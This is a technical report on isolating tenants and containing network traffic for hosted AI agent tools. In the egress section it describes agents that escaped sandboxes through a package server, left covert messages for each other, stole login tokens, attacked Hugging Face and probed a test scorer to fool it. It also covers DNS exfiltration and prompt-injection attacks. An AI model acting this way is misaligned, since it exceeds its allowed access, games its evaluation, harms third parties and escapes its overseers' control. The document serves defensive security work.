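A tool that runs SQL written by the model needs stricter access control, because that SQL could change the tenant setting. The operator can give each tenant its own database account and base the policy on the account's name. Tenant-scoped cloud credentials similarly restrict access to stored files.

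Someone who works for two tenants, such as a consultant, should choose one at login or on a screen outside the conversation. Otherwise, the choice is again left to the model.

### Sessions and connections

Protecting the orders table isn't enough if the service copies its contents elsewhere. Agent services keep several kinds of shared state, and each needs its own tenant check.

A session holds the conversation and intermediate results. The simplest mistake is to look up a session by its identifier alone, which gives its contents to anyone who presents that identifier. Long random identifiers are hard to guess, but they don't help if the service attaches the wrong one to a request. The server should also check on every lookup that the session's tenant and user match those in the verified token.

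Microsoft recommends storing session data under a key that combines the tenant, user and session, and deleting the data after a short time, such as 30 minutes. It also recommends partitioning the database by the same three values. A query may still be able to search across partitions, so the service needs an access rule as well.

Errors can also occur when a server handles many requests at once. If the program stores the current tenant in one variable that all requests share, the wholesaler's request can overwrite the value while the retailer's request is waiting for a reply. The program should instead store the tenant's identity with each request.

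cside, a security vendor, describes similar faults in the layers that carry traffic. A router can reuse a connection incorrectly, or a proxy can merge one customer's reply into another's. For example, if a user cancels a request, its reply may still arrive and wait on the connection for whoever uses it next. The server can prevent this by matching every reply to its request and closing any connection left in an uncertain state.

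### Cached tool results

A tool-result cache saves earlier answers so that the service doesn't repeat the work. Suppose it stores them under the tool's name and arguments. The safer lookup tool no longer takes a tenant argument, so the retailer's and the wholesaler's requests for Hill Street Café look identical. The second company to ask gets the first company's order from the cache, without the database policy being checked.

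The cache key must therefore include the tenant from the verified token. It should also include the user or their permissions if employees of one company can see different records. Leaving a needed field out of the key exposes the record itself, which a timing leak from a prompt cache does not.

Some services also reuse an answer when a new question merely resembles an old one. They need to restrict the search to one tenant before comparing the questions.

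### Vector indexes

A vector index helps an agent find documents by meaning. The service converts each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. Two companies' refund policies may have very similar numbers, so a search without a tenant filter can easily return the wrong company's policy.

It also matters whether the service filters passages during the search or afterward. Suppose 500 companies have equal numbers of similar documents, and the service finds the ten closest passages before removing those that belong to other tenants. An average of only 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 passages per search would belong to the retailer, so most searches would return nothing, and a developer might be tempted to loosen the filter. Filtering during the search avoids this problem and keeps other tenants' passages out of the application. Tests in *Securing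 the Agent* showed that it adds little delay.

The service must also label each passage with the correct tenant when it adds the passage to the index. It should take the tenant from the uploader's login, because the document's text could contain any tenant's name. When a customer deletes a document, the service must also delete its passages from the index.

### Long-term memory

Agents may save facts from one conversation for use in later ones. If the service stores these memories under the agent's name, every customer of that agent shares them. An email address isn't a safe key either, because a consultant may use the same address at two companies. The key must include both the tenant and the user, again taken from the verified token.

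The problem is harder when a provider lets an agent learn general lessons from all its customers. After a conversation with the retailer, the agent might save the rule that loyal customers get 15 per cent off. The wholesaler's agent could then reveal the retailer's pricing or apply the discount to the wholesaler's orders. Shared memory also lets an attacker plant an instruction once and have other tenants' agents read it for months. The provider should keep anything from customer conversations out of shared memory until a person has reviewed it.

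### Logs and traces

A trace records each step an agent takes, often including the full prompt and every tool result. It can still contain a retailer's orders long after the session has ended. Those orders can reach another customer through mistakes such as showing traces on a customer dashboard without a tenant filter or letting a support agent search everyone's logs to answer one customer's question.

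Removing logs altogether would make an incident like Asana's impossible to investigate. UpGuard recommends detailed records of every request. A provider can keep much of the detail an investigation needs by logging the user, the tenant, the tool and the identifiers of the returned records, but not their contents. If it also logs which tenant owns each record, a mismatch between the owner and the requester would trigger an alarm, and after a leak the provider could tell each customer which records had gone where.

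Microsoft suggests scanning replies for personal information as a last resort. This can catch an obvious leak, but a scanner can't determine whose data it has found. It therefore can't distinguish a correct reply that gives the retailer a list of its own customers from a breach that sends the same list to the wholesaler.

### Testing with planted records

An agent's strange reply is poor evidence of a leak, because models can invent convincing details. In milesrichardson-edb, in *[Bug] Potential session/cache leakage between workspace instances or consumer accounts*, a business user of the coding agent Claude Code reported that it had suddenly asked what bricks to use for a Minecraft temple. The question could have come from another user's session, or the model could have invented it.

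In *Cross-session content leakage*, staff at Cursor, an AI code editor, attributed a similar report to hallucination. They pointed out that the unfamiliar file paths didn't exist in the user's workspace, but this is weak evidence because another customer's files wouldn't exist there either. In *Foreign code in agent response*, staff checked the session's logs and found that the whole conversation belonged to one account. That is better evidence, though such logs could miss a mix-up in a layer they don't cover.

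A provider can tell leaked data from invented data by creating two test tenants and planting a record with a different long random code in each place where the tenants' data is stored. A model could not invent these codes, so if one from tenant A's memory appears in tenant B's results, the provider knows that data leaked and where it came from.

The tester then signs in as tenant B and tries to obtain tenant A's records. The requests should describe a record, such as "the café's last order", without including its code, because an agent might repeat a code from the question. Some tests should call the tools directly with tenant A's identifiers, because a missing access check could go unnoticed if the model never requests another tenant's data. The tester should search for the codes in the final replies, raw tool results, saved memories and logs.

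Tenant A must also be able to find its own records, because a search that returns nothing to anyone would otherwise pass every test. The tester should repeat all the tests with the tenants reversed, and again after deleting records or removing a user's access.

Finding faults that depend on timing takes many test requests under heavy load. If a bug mixes up tenants once in every 10,000 requests, and each request is independent, 1,000 test requests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). It takes about 30,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Tests should include cancelled requests and simultaneous calls from both tenants, because connections and shared variables go wrong under those conditions.

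Planted records can also reveal leaks that no test query would find. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a study in which the security company Dragos put unique web addresses and traceable credentials into about two million prompts to AI services. Third parties later opened some of the addresses and used AWS credentials from the prompts. Dragos reported evidence of compromised providers and of unauthorised access by companies that resell model services, so its results don't measure accidental leaks between tenants. A provider can use the same method in its test tenants, with credentials that grant no access and trigger an alert when someone tries them.

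## Can a tool's outbound network traffic be contained?

Egress controls, which restrict the network traffic leaving an environment, can stop most direct connections to unapproved destinations. They are much less reliable at stopping data from leaving through a service the tool is allowed to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, only a service for installing software packages. They exploited flaws in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

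Cutting off the network completely would rule out many useful tasks. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) points out that an agent may need to copy code from a repository, install a package, query a database or upload its result. But an open connection lets a hostile script send out whatever it can read, even when the microVM's isolation is working.

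### What each filter can check

A private network has routes only to services the operator has chosen, such as the retailer's order database. The operator has to trust those services, because any with their own internet access might pass data on.

Address rules allow or block traffic to particular numerical internet addresses, whatever its type. They suit private networks with fixed addresses. On the public internet, one address can host many unrelated websites, so an address rule can't determine which of them receives the data.

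A program normally finds a website's address by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS). A DNS filter blocks lookups of unapproved names, but a script that already has the address can connect without a lookup.

Vercel's firewall also checks the server name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. Vercel preferred this to an ordinary web proxy, which handles only web traffic and requires programs to cooperate. However, the program in the sandbox chooses the name it sends. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a matching name can't guarantee who serves the request. For example, a large hosting network might accept a connection under an approved name and then deliver the request to another customer's site.

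TLS 1.3, the current encryption standard for web traffic, encrypts the certificate that a server uses to prove its identity. A filter that only watches the connection therefore cannot check the certificate to detect an impostor.

A decrypting proxy can check both the certificate and the request. The sandbox's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request and opens a second connection to the destination. This works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificates in place of the website's. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox, so one stolen key wouldn't expose other sandboxes' traffic. A decrypting proxy can allow downloads from one folder and refuse uploads, but it can't check what the destination will do with a request. It also handles passwords and customer data in readable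 form, which makes it a valuable target.

Simple mistakes can defeat any of these filters. Tuttle mentions an empty list of approved sites that allows everything, and a firewall and proxy that interpret the same name differently.

### DNS lookups from AgentCore

A DNS lookup can carry data. If a DNS server has no stored answer for a name, it sends the query to the server responsible for that domain. A script can put data into the name it looks up, and the domain's owner receives the data and can send instructions back in the reply.

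AWS originally advertised the sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that DNS lookups still left the sandbox. Its researchers used them to control an interpreter remotely and copy test files that the interpreter's AWS role could read. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) presents similar research from Unit 42. An attacker would first need to run code in the interpreter, which they could do through a prompt injection or a compromised version of one of its more than 270 third-party packages.

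The channel is slow, but it can carry small secrets. If each lookup carried 45 bytes, a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one lookup, while a 1 MB spreadsheet would take about 22,000 (1,000,000 ÷ 45), which a monitoring system should notice.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix on 1 November, withdrew it by 17 November and decided in December to change its documentation instead. AWS rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. It closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

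AWS said it had deliberately enabled DNS because the interpreter needed it to reach S3. This doesn't explain why the sandbox could also look up domain names belonging to unrelated third parties.

AWS had recommended VPC mode, which puts the interpreter in the customer's own private network, for customers who wanted full control. Gębala tested this mode on 26 April and reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that DNS lookups could still carry data out unless the customer also added a DNS firewall.

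Other providers handle DNS lookups differently. Vercel applies its list of approved domains to lookups as well as connections. A preview of Cloudflare's guide says DNS stays available when a customer disables internet access, though lookups go to Cloudflare's own servers. E2B's *Internet access* documentation says that filtering by domain also allows traffic to a public DNS server by default. A customer should therefore ask whether a lookup for an unapproved name can leave the provider's network.

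### Approved destinations that pass data on

In an example from Cloudflare's announcement, a sandbox can connect to github.com, where programmers store and share code. Anyone can open an account there. A comment in the retailer's spreadsheet could contain instructions for the agent to upload the file to an attacker's repository, along with a password for that repository. Address rules, DNS filters and server-name checks would all allow the upload because github.com is an approved name.

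A decrypting proxy could restrict the agent to the retailer's own repository. Scanning uploaded files would help less, because a script can encrypt or disguise the data first. E2B advises customers to use dedicated endpoints or their own proxy. An address that only the retailer can write to and read from is much safer than one that all of a service's customers share.

A destination can also pass data on without accepting an upload. On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR published a way around Vercel Sandbox's network filter. Smalley reports that AIR designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing data from the sandbox to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so its own traffic looked normal.

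According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to The Record, the news site that published Smalley's report. The flaw appeared to be longstanding. AIR found no sign that anyone had used it but couldn't rule that out.

The difficulty arises because the forbidden connection starts at a server that Vercel may not control. Decrypting the traffic would probably block this route, since the sandbox's certificate would reach only the proxy. Tuttle writes that Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains where a customer has asked it to inspect or change requests. Decrypting everything would expose much more private data to the firewall and could break programs that accept only a particular server's certificate.

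### A package service with its own internet access

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) says the test sandboxes could use the network only to install packages through an internal server. That server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from public sources and kept copies for later requests.

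The sandboxes belonged to OpenAI's own test runs, not to outside customers. The incident is still a useful test of multitenancy because the runs shared one service and OpenAI intended to keep them apart.

Artifactory needed the internet access that the sandboxes lacked. Agents found flaws that let them make it send requests to destinations they chose, a form of server-side request forgery. In its technical report, OpenAI dates their first success to 26 May, during earlier training runs. By late June, agents had also gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

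On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, a package service, instead. The controls still worked after the sandbox failed, but they couldn't block Artifactory without stopping the work that depended on it.

### A message board for isolated agents

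OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared Artifactory login that let them write files, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw.

OpenAI removed the shared login from new test runs in early July. On 8 July, agents started a new message board by writing messages as folder names in Artifactory's cache. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the board for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

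Agents could write to the board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see what others had fetched even before anyone left a message. A download can therefore reveal information to other tenants if the service records it in a cache they can read.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, because they shared passwords, files and attack methods. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the others. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An operator who estimates risk from what a single sandboxed agent can do would miss the capability that agents gain by sharing.

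Impossible tasks probably encouraged the behaviour. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI initially said the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

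The METR and Redwood investigation was independent but limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The numbers of agents and messages are estimates, but errors of a few per cent wouldn't change the finding that the isolation failed.

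Two months after the incident, Check Point published a demonstration against ChatGPT that used a shared package service in much the same way, but between different customers' accounts.

### Another company's sandbox as a relay

The agents also took over a hosted code-execution tool outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud computing company Modal ran an application there that accepted code without a login. The agents gained administrator rights in the customer's container and sent requests elsewhere from it. Hugging Face called the container an "external launchpad" in its technical timeline, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

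Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform or its isolation, and OpenAI reported the same. The isolation between Modal's customers apparently worked, but it did not protect Hugging Face because the container could still make outbound connections. Providers of code-execution tools therefore need to limit outbound traffic to protect outsiders as well as their own customers. Applications that run code should also require a login.

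OpenAI found that agents had used four exposed accounts on four outside services during the incident, one of them as a relay and another for storage. The agents also passed data through public screenshot and text-sharing sites, which they did not need to break into. Blocking a few suspicious addresses would have done little, because the agents had so many other routes.

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The attack came from many short-lived sandboxes, with instructions stored on public services. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model the agents used.

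### A safer package service

An operator can avoid using Artifactory as a relay by having one machine download packages and another serve them. The first machine downloads an approved set on a schedule and copies it to the second, a fixed mirror. Sandboxes can reach only the mirror, which has no internet access. A flaw in the mirror might still let an attacker damage it, but wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet.

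The mirror should also be read-only, and requests from one sandbox shouldn't change anything another can see. This rules out a shared cache that adds packages on demand. Each sandbox needs its own login, so the operator can trace a request and cut off one sandbox without stopping the rest.

A shared service can spread hostile code too. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, though it found no evidence that another test run had used the replacement. Sandboxes can guard against this by checking each image or package against a hash that the operator stores outside the shared service.

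After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and required microVMs for the sandboxes. A microVM alone wouldn't have stopped the agents from using the package service. The ban on even indirect internet access for high-risk work is more relevant. Two separate sets of network controls enforce it, one at the sandbox and another across the cluster. The cluster-wide controls are useful because an attack like PwnEscape could compromise the host that runs the sandbox controls.

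### How much access should a tool have?

The table compares four levels of access for a hosted code interpreter. A broker is a program outside the sandbox that carries out a few named operations for the sandbox.

| Access | Tasks it permits | Main failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Analysing uploaded files with libraries already in the sandbox | The script's output can carry data to an agent that has other tools |
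| Fixed package mirror | The same work with additional approved libraries | A hostile or outdated package runs in the sandbox |
| Narrow broker | Named operations, such as looking up a customer's last order | A script misuses a permitted operation, or a flaw in the broker exposes its credentials |
| Open connection with monitoring | Web research and work with unfamiliar services | Data leaves before anyone responds |

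The interpreter should have no network access for the sales manager's original question, because the spreadsheet is already in the sandbox and the usual Python libraries are enough. But the interpreter still returns its result to the agent, so if a script prints the customer list and the agent also has a browser, a prompt injection could cause the agent to send the list to a website. The operator therefore has to consider all the agent's tools together, and might withhold the browser while the agent handles customer records.

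A package mirror suits longer analysis or programming tasks. Vercel and Cloudflare both let customers change network rules while a sandbox is running, so an operator can install packages, close the connection and only then copy in the spreadsheet. A hostile package would have no customer data to send while the connection was open.

A broker is the best option when the agent needs live data from a known system. It can also keep the password outside the sandbox through credential injection, but only if it sends the password to the right place. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a 2026 flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let an add-on approved by a developer send the developer's real API key to an attacker. The broker should also limit how many records a script can obtain through repeated lookups.

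Open outbound access makes sense for research on public websites, preferably in a sandbox without private data or valuable credentials. Monitoring is a weak substitute for those limits. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network, but those on call decided not to stop the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened.

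OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An alert within that time could interrupt an attack lasting several days, but a script could send a 50 MB customer file in about four seconds over a 100 Mbps connection.

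## Can hardware protect a tool from the cloud operator?

Hardware can stop a cloud operator's software from reading a tool's memory, and it can give customers signed evidence of which code started. The operator can still switch the tool off, and researchers with physical access to the machine defeated the protection using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Hardware also doesn't prevent a tool from misusing data it has permission to read.

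Cloud administrators can normally read a sandbox's memory. Confidential computing uses the processor to protect that memory, so the customer trusts the chip maker instead of the operator's hypervisor and staff.

### From encrypted memory to a released key

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. If the retailer's code interpreter ran in one, the protection would begin with encryption. A security processor on the chip creates a random key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips. Data stays readable inside the processor's caches. The hypervisor never has the key, so it gets only ciphertext if it reads the virtual machine's memory. The processor also encrypts the virtual machine's registers, which hold the values it is working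 on, whenever the virtual machine pauses.

Encryption alone isn't enough, because the hypervisor still controls which physical page of memory each guest address maps to. Even without reading a page, it could replace it with an old copy, such as an access list from before the retailer removed an employee. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records which guest owns each page and at which address the page belongs. The processor checks this table whenever the guest uses its private memory. If the hypervisor maps a new page to an address, the hardware marks the page as unaccepted, and only the guest can accept it. If the guest finds an unaccepted page where it had already accepted one, the hypervisor has interfered and the guest should shut down.

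The security processor also measures the guest as it loads, by computing a fingerprint of the starting contents. For each page i, it calculates:

hᵢ = SHA-384(hᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

SHA-384 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that is practically impossible to match with a different input. Each hash is calculated partly from the previous one, so changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value. This measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, and the initial files. It doesn't cover programs the guest loads later.

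In attestation, the security processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings. The retailer would first send the guest a fresh random number. The guest creates a new encryption key pair and has the processor include a hash of the random number and the public key in the report. The retailer's verifier then checks five things:

- The signature leads back to AMD, and AMD hasn't revoked the certificate.
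- The firmware is recent enough.
- Debugging access is off.
- The measurement matches the approved interpreter.
- The report contains the right random number and public key.

The verifier releases the key to the retailer's spreadsheet only after the measurement matches, and it encrypts the key so that only this guest can read it. Meanwhile, the spreadsheet can stay encrypted in the cloud's storage. If the operator starts an altered interpreter, the measurement won't match and the verifier won't release the key.

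The verifier has to run somewhere the cloud operator doesn't control, or the operator could approve its own altered code. If only the tool's vendor checks the report, the retailer is protected from the operator but still has to trust the vendor.

### AMD, Intel and NVIDIA

Intel's equivalent, TDX, also protects whole virtual machines. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that existing services can move into TDX fairly easily, but that it offers less structure for separating components inside the protected machine. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all offer SEV-SNP, and Azure and Google Cloud also offer TDX.

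NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work only with a confidential virtual machine from AMD or Intel. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how this works on the H100. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys, then exchange encrypted data through a buffer that the host can see. The GPU decrypts the data into a region of its memory that the host can't access, and also produces its own attestation report.

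| Technology | What it protects | What the operator can still see | What the operator can still deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's memory and registers | Timing, memory access patterns and anything in shared memory | Processor time, memory or the whole machine |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine's data while in use | Timing, access patterns and traffic volume | Processor time, memory or the whole machine |
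| NVIDIA H100 | Protected GPU memory and transfers to the virtual machine | Some details of commands and the timing of transfers | Use of the GPU |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | The same, with added encryption of GPU memory and of links between GPUs | Timing and scheduling | Use of the GPUs and of the network that joins them |

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out. Software on the host still can't read the protected region, and the memory would be hard to probe physically because it sits inside the GPU's package.

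Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands but left most of the surrounding information readable. An attacker on the host could follow the commands' progress and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some. Large transfers took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. The researchers couldn't assess every attack route because much of NVIDIA's software is closed source.

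On Blackwell, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that the host still assigns the GPUs and manages the network between them. The customer can check that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the network appears healthy.

Confidential computing usually slows language models only slightly. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which confidential GPUs processed 4 to 8 per cent less work, with a smaller loss for larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings make confidential processing perform almost as well as ordinary processing.

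### Omega

A provider could give every agent its own confidential virtual machine, but *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* found that each machine took about 18 seconds to start. AMD's hardware also limits a server to about 500 of these machines. The paper presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and connects it to a confidential GPU.

Omega assumes that an attacker controls the cloud's hypervisor, host operating system, network, storage and scheduler. It treats models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them. After that, it assumes each component behaves as measured and doesn't defend against its later compromise. Its threat model also excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service.

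SEV-SNP lets a guest divide its software among four privilege levels, from 0 (the most powerful) to 3. For each page of memory, the hardware records what each level may do. Omega's design uses three of them:

- Level 0 runs a small monitor that records which software starts and sets the other levels' permissions.
- Level 1 runs the platform, which manages storage, the GPU and the agents.
- Level 2 runs the agents and the language model, without direct access to the network.

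The levels protect the platform from the agents but not the agents from each other, because all the agents run at level 2. The platform separates the agents by giving each one its own page tables, much as an operating system separates programs. The platform is built on Linux, so a flaw in it could expose every agent in the virtual machine, as a kernel flaw can with containers. A cautious provider would therefore put only one customer's agents in each confidential virtual machine.

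To use a tool, an agent sends an MCP message to the orchestrator at level 1. The orchestrator checks the message against rules that the agent can't change. A rule can name the permitted servers and functions, restrict a function's inputs, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. If the call passes, the platform sends it to the tool; otherwise, the agent receives an error.

Messages between agents use a separate protocol, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), and go through the same check. Agents in the same virtual machine then exchange them through shared memory, which was three to seven times faster than the usual network connection. Omega logs each action in a form that reveals later tampering.

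Omega also attests to each result. It measures the platform, model and agent once, then adds measurements of the user's input, the rules and the output for each request. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. The input and output took about 0.2 seconds.

The researchers compared Omega with three other ways of running agents, using tasks on simulated websites and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

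| Deployment | Start-up time per agent | Time to the model's first token | Omega's time per agent turn, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | About 0.03 s | 20.4 ms | 36% longer |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 6.5 s | 22.7 ms | 7% longer |
| Confidential virtual machines | 18.1 s | 31.8 ms | 5–20% shorter |
| Omega | About 0.1 s | 31.3 ms | – |

Omega also used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential virtual machines. It was roughly as fast as ordinary virtual machines, but clearly slower than containers. The claim in the paper's summary that Omega matches the speed of deployments without confidential computing is therefore roughly true for virtual machines but not for containers.

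The prototype lacked the platform's privilege levels and measured start-up, so these tests don't show how well the levels would resist an attack. The researchers estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the time a task takes. A ten-turn task would need 23 calls to the platform and 46 switches between levels. At about 0.01 milliseconds each, the switches would take less than half a millisecond in total. The times per turn also exclude measuring components for attestation.

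In a separate test, the researchers attacked agents by injecting instructions, such as one to email a user's keys to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time without Omega's rules and never with them, although blocking one type of attack relied on the user refusing a request for approval. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the result shows only that Omega enforces a good rule. Customers would still have to write one. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the model's response time.

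Blocking an attack didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The best model made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of ordinary requests. With injected instructions in its context, that fell to 71 per cent without the rules and 81 per cent with them.

### Work since Omega

Forough and colleagues consider Omega one of the more complete systems of its kind, but they found no widely established way to protect an agent and all its connections. Companies already use the underlying hardware. They cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 per cent said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent said theirs were testing it. Customers can rent the GPU version, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two language models on a confidential cloud machine.

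Newer research focuses on the connection between agents and tools. Forough and colleagues describe AttestMCP, an extension of MCP that lets an agent check evidence of a tool server's identity and capabilities. It makes impersonating a server harder but doesn't check whether the server's answers are true or safe.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a simpler check. Before the first call, the agent's software verifies a signed statement about the server and limits the agent to a fixed list of that server's tools. The statement shows that someone trusted has approved the server but, unlike a hardware report, doesn't prove which code the server is running.

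### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The most serious objection to confidential computing is that someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat it cheaply. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a memory module for less than 50 euros that broke the protection of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects parts of a program, in an attack they called Battering RAM. According to The Hacker News (2025), the module behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The processor checks its page table before the request reaches the module, so it can't detect the change. The attack works on servers with DDR4 memory.

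*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended physical attacks to DDR5, the newer type of memory. The attack records traffic between the processor and memory using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. An earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000. The attacker must also alter the host's kernel, which a cloud operator can do anyway. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) puts the attack time at three minutes.

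TEE.fail works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers built a dictionary of known values and their ciphertexts, then used it to work out a secret key. On a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted the key used to certify its attestation reports. They could then sign valid-looking reports for unprotected software.

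The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine. These chips can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device attached to the memory.

Neither chip maker plans to fix this. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change how current processors encrypt memory.

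Defenders of the technology can reply that large data centres restrict who can touch a server. This is a good answer if the attacker is a remote intruder or an administrator with only software access, but a weaker one if the customer distrusts the cloud company itself. Asad and colleagues point out that the company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware, so the customer has to trust it to guard the hardware while distrusting it to run the hypervisor.

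Forged attestation also makes guarding data centres less effective, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use forged reports to pose as a protected machine. A customer that checks only for a genuine Intel signature might send its data to the attacker. Some services have responded by verifying that a machine is in a known data centre or by accepting only processors on an approved list.

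Attackers don't always need physical access. Asad and colleagues describe researchers who used only software to extract the secret that attestation relies on from AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, which let them forge attestation reports. The first flaw in that attack has since been fixed in AMD's chips. Processor side channels also remain a risk.

### Attested code can still do harm

Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is safe. If a vendor builds a backdoor into its tool, the tool still produces a valid report. A measurement becomes more useful when the vendor publishes the tool's source code and anyone can rebuild exactly the same program from it. An auditor can then review the code once, and every customer can check that the tool runs the reviewed version.

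Frequent updates complicate this because each one changes the measurement. SEV-SNP can instead let a customer accept any version signed by an approved party. That saves work, but the customer then depends on the signer's judgement and the security of the signing key.

For a code interpreter, the attestation report can identify the interpreter but not the scripts that the model writes later. The report also doesn't show whether an attacker has exploited a flaw since the machine started.

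The same limit applies to an agent's guardrail, software meant to block harmful behaviour. Proof that the guardrail ran doesn't show that it caught everything. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explores attestation for guardrails.

A protected tool can also follow instructions from a prompt injection or misuse a valid token. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single malicious email make Microsoft Copilot send out private data without the user doing anything. Encrypting Copilot's memory would not have prevented this, because Copilot had permission to read the data.

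Omega checks tool calls inside the protected machine, where the cloud operator can't switch the checks off. This is an advantage over an ordinary gateway. But if a rule allows the agent to email patients' records to a hospital address, Omega can't distinguish an email prompted by a doctor from one prompted by a hidden instruction.

### A hospital's record-analysis tool

A hospital might use a hosted tool to search patients' records and write summaries for doctors. The tool and its language model run in a public cloud, in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. The records stay encrypted in storage, and a server at the hospital releases the key only after checking the attestation reports. The table covers the five sources of harm for this tool.

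| Source of harm | What the hardware addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tenant | An attacker who escapes to the host still can't read the tool's memory directly | Side channels, crashes of the host and mistakes in any service the tenants share |
| Agent misled by prompt injection | Nothing directly | A referral letter with hidden instructions could make the agent send out records |
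| Agent that exceeds its instructions | Nothing directly | The agent could overwrite a diagnosis it was only asked to summarise |
| Malicious or compromised tool | The hospital can withhold the key if the tool's measured code has changed | Harmful code in an approved version, flaws exploited after launch and outside tools that receive records |
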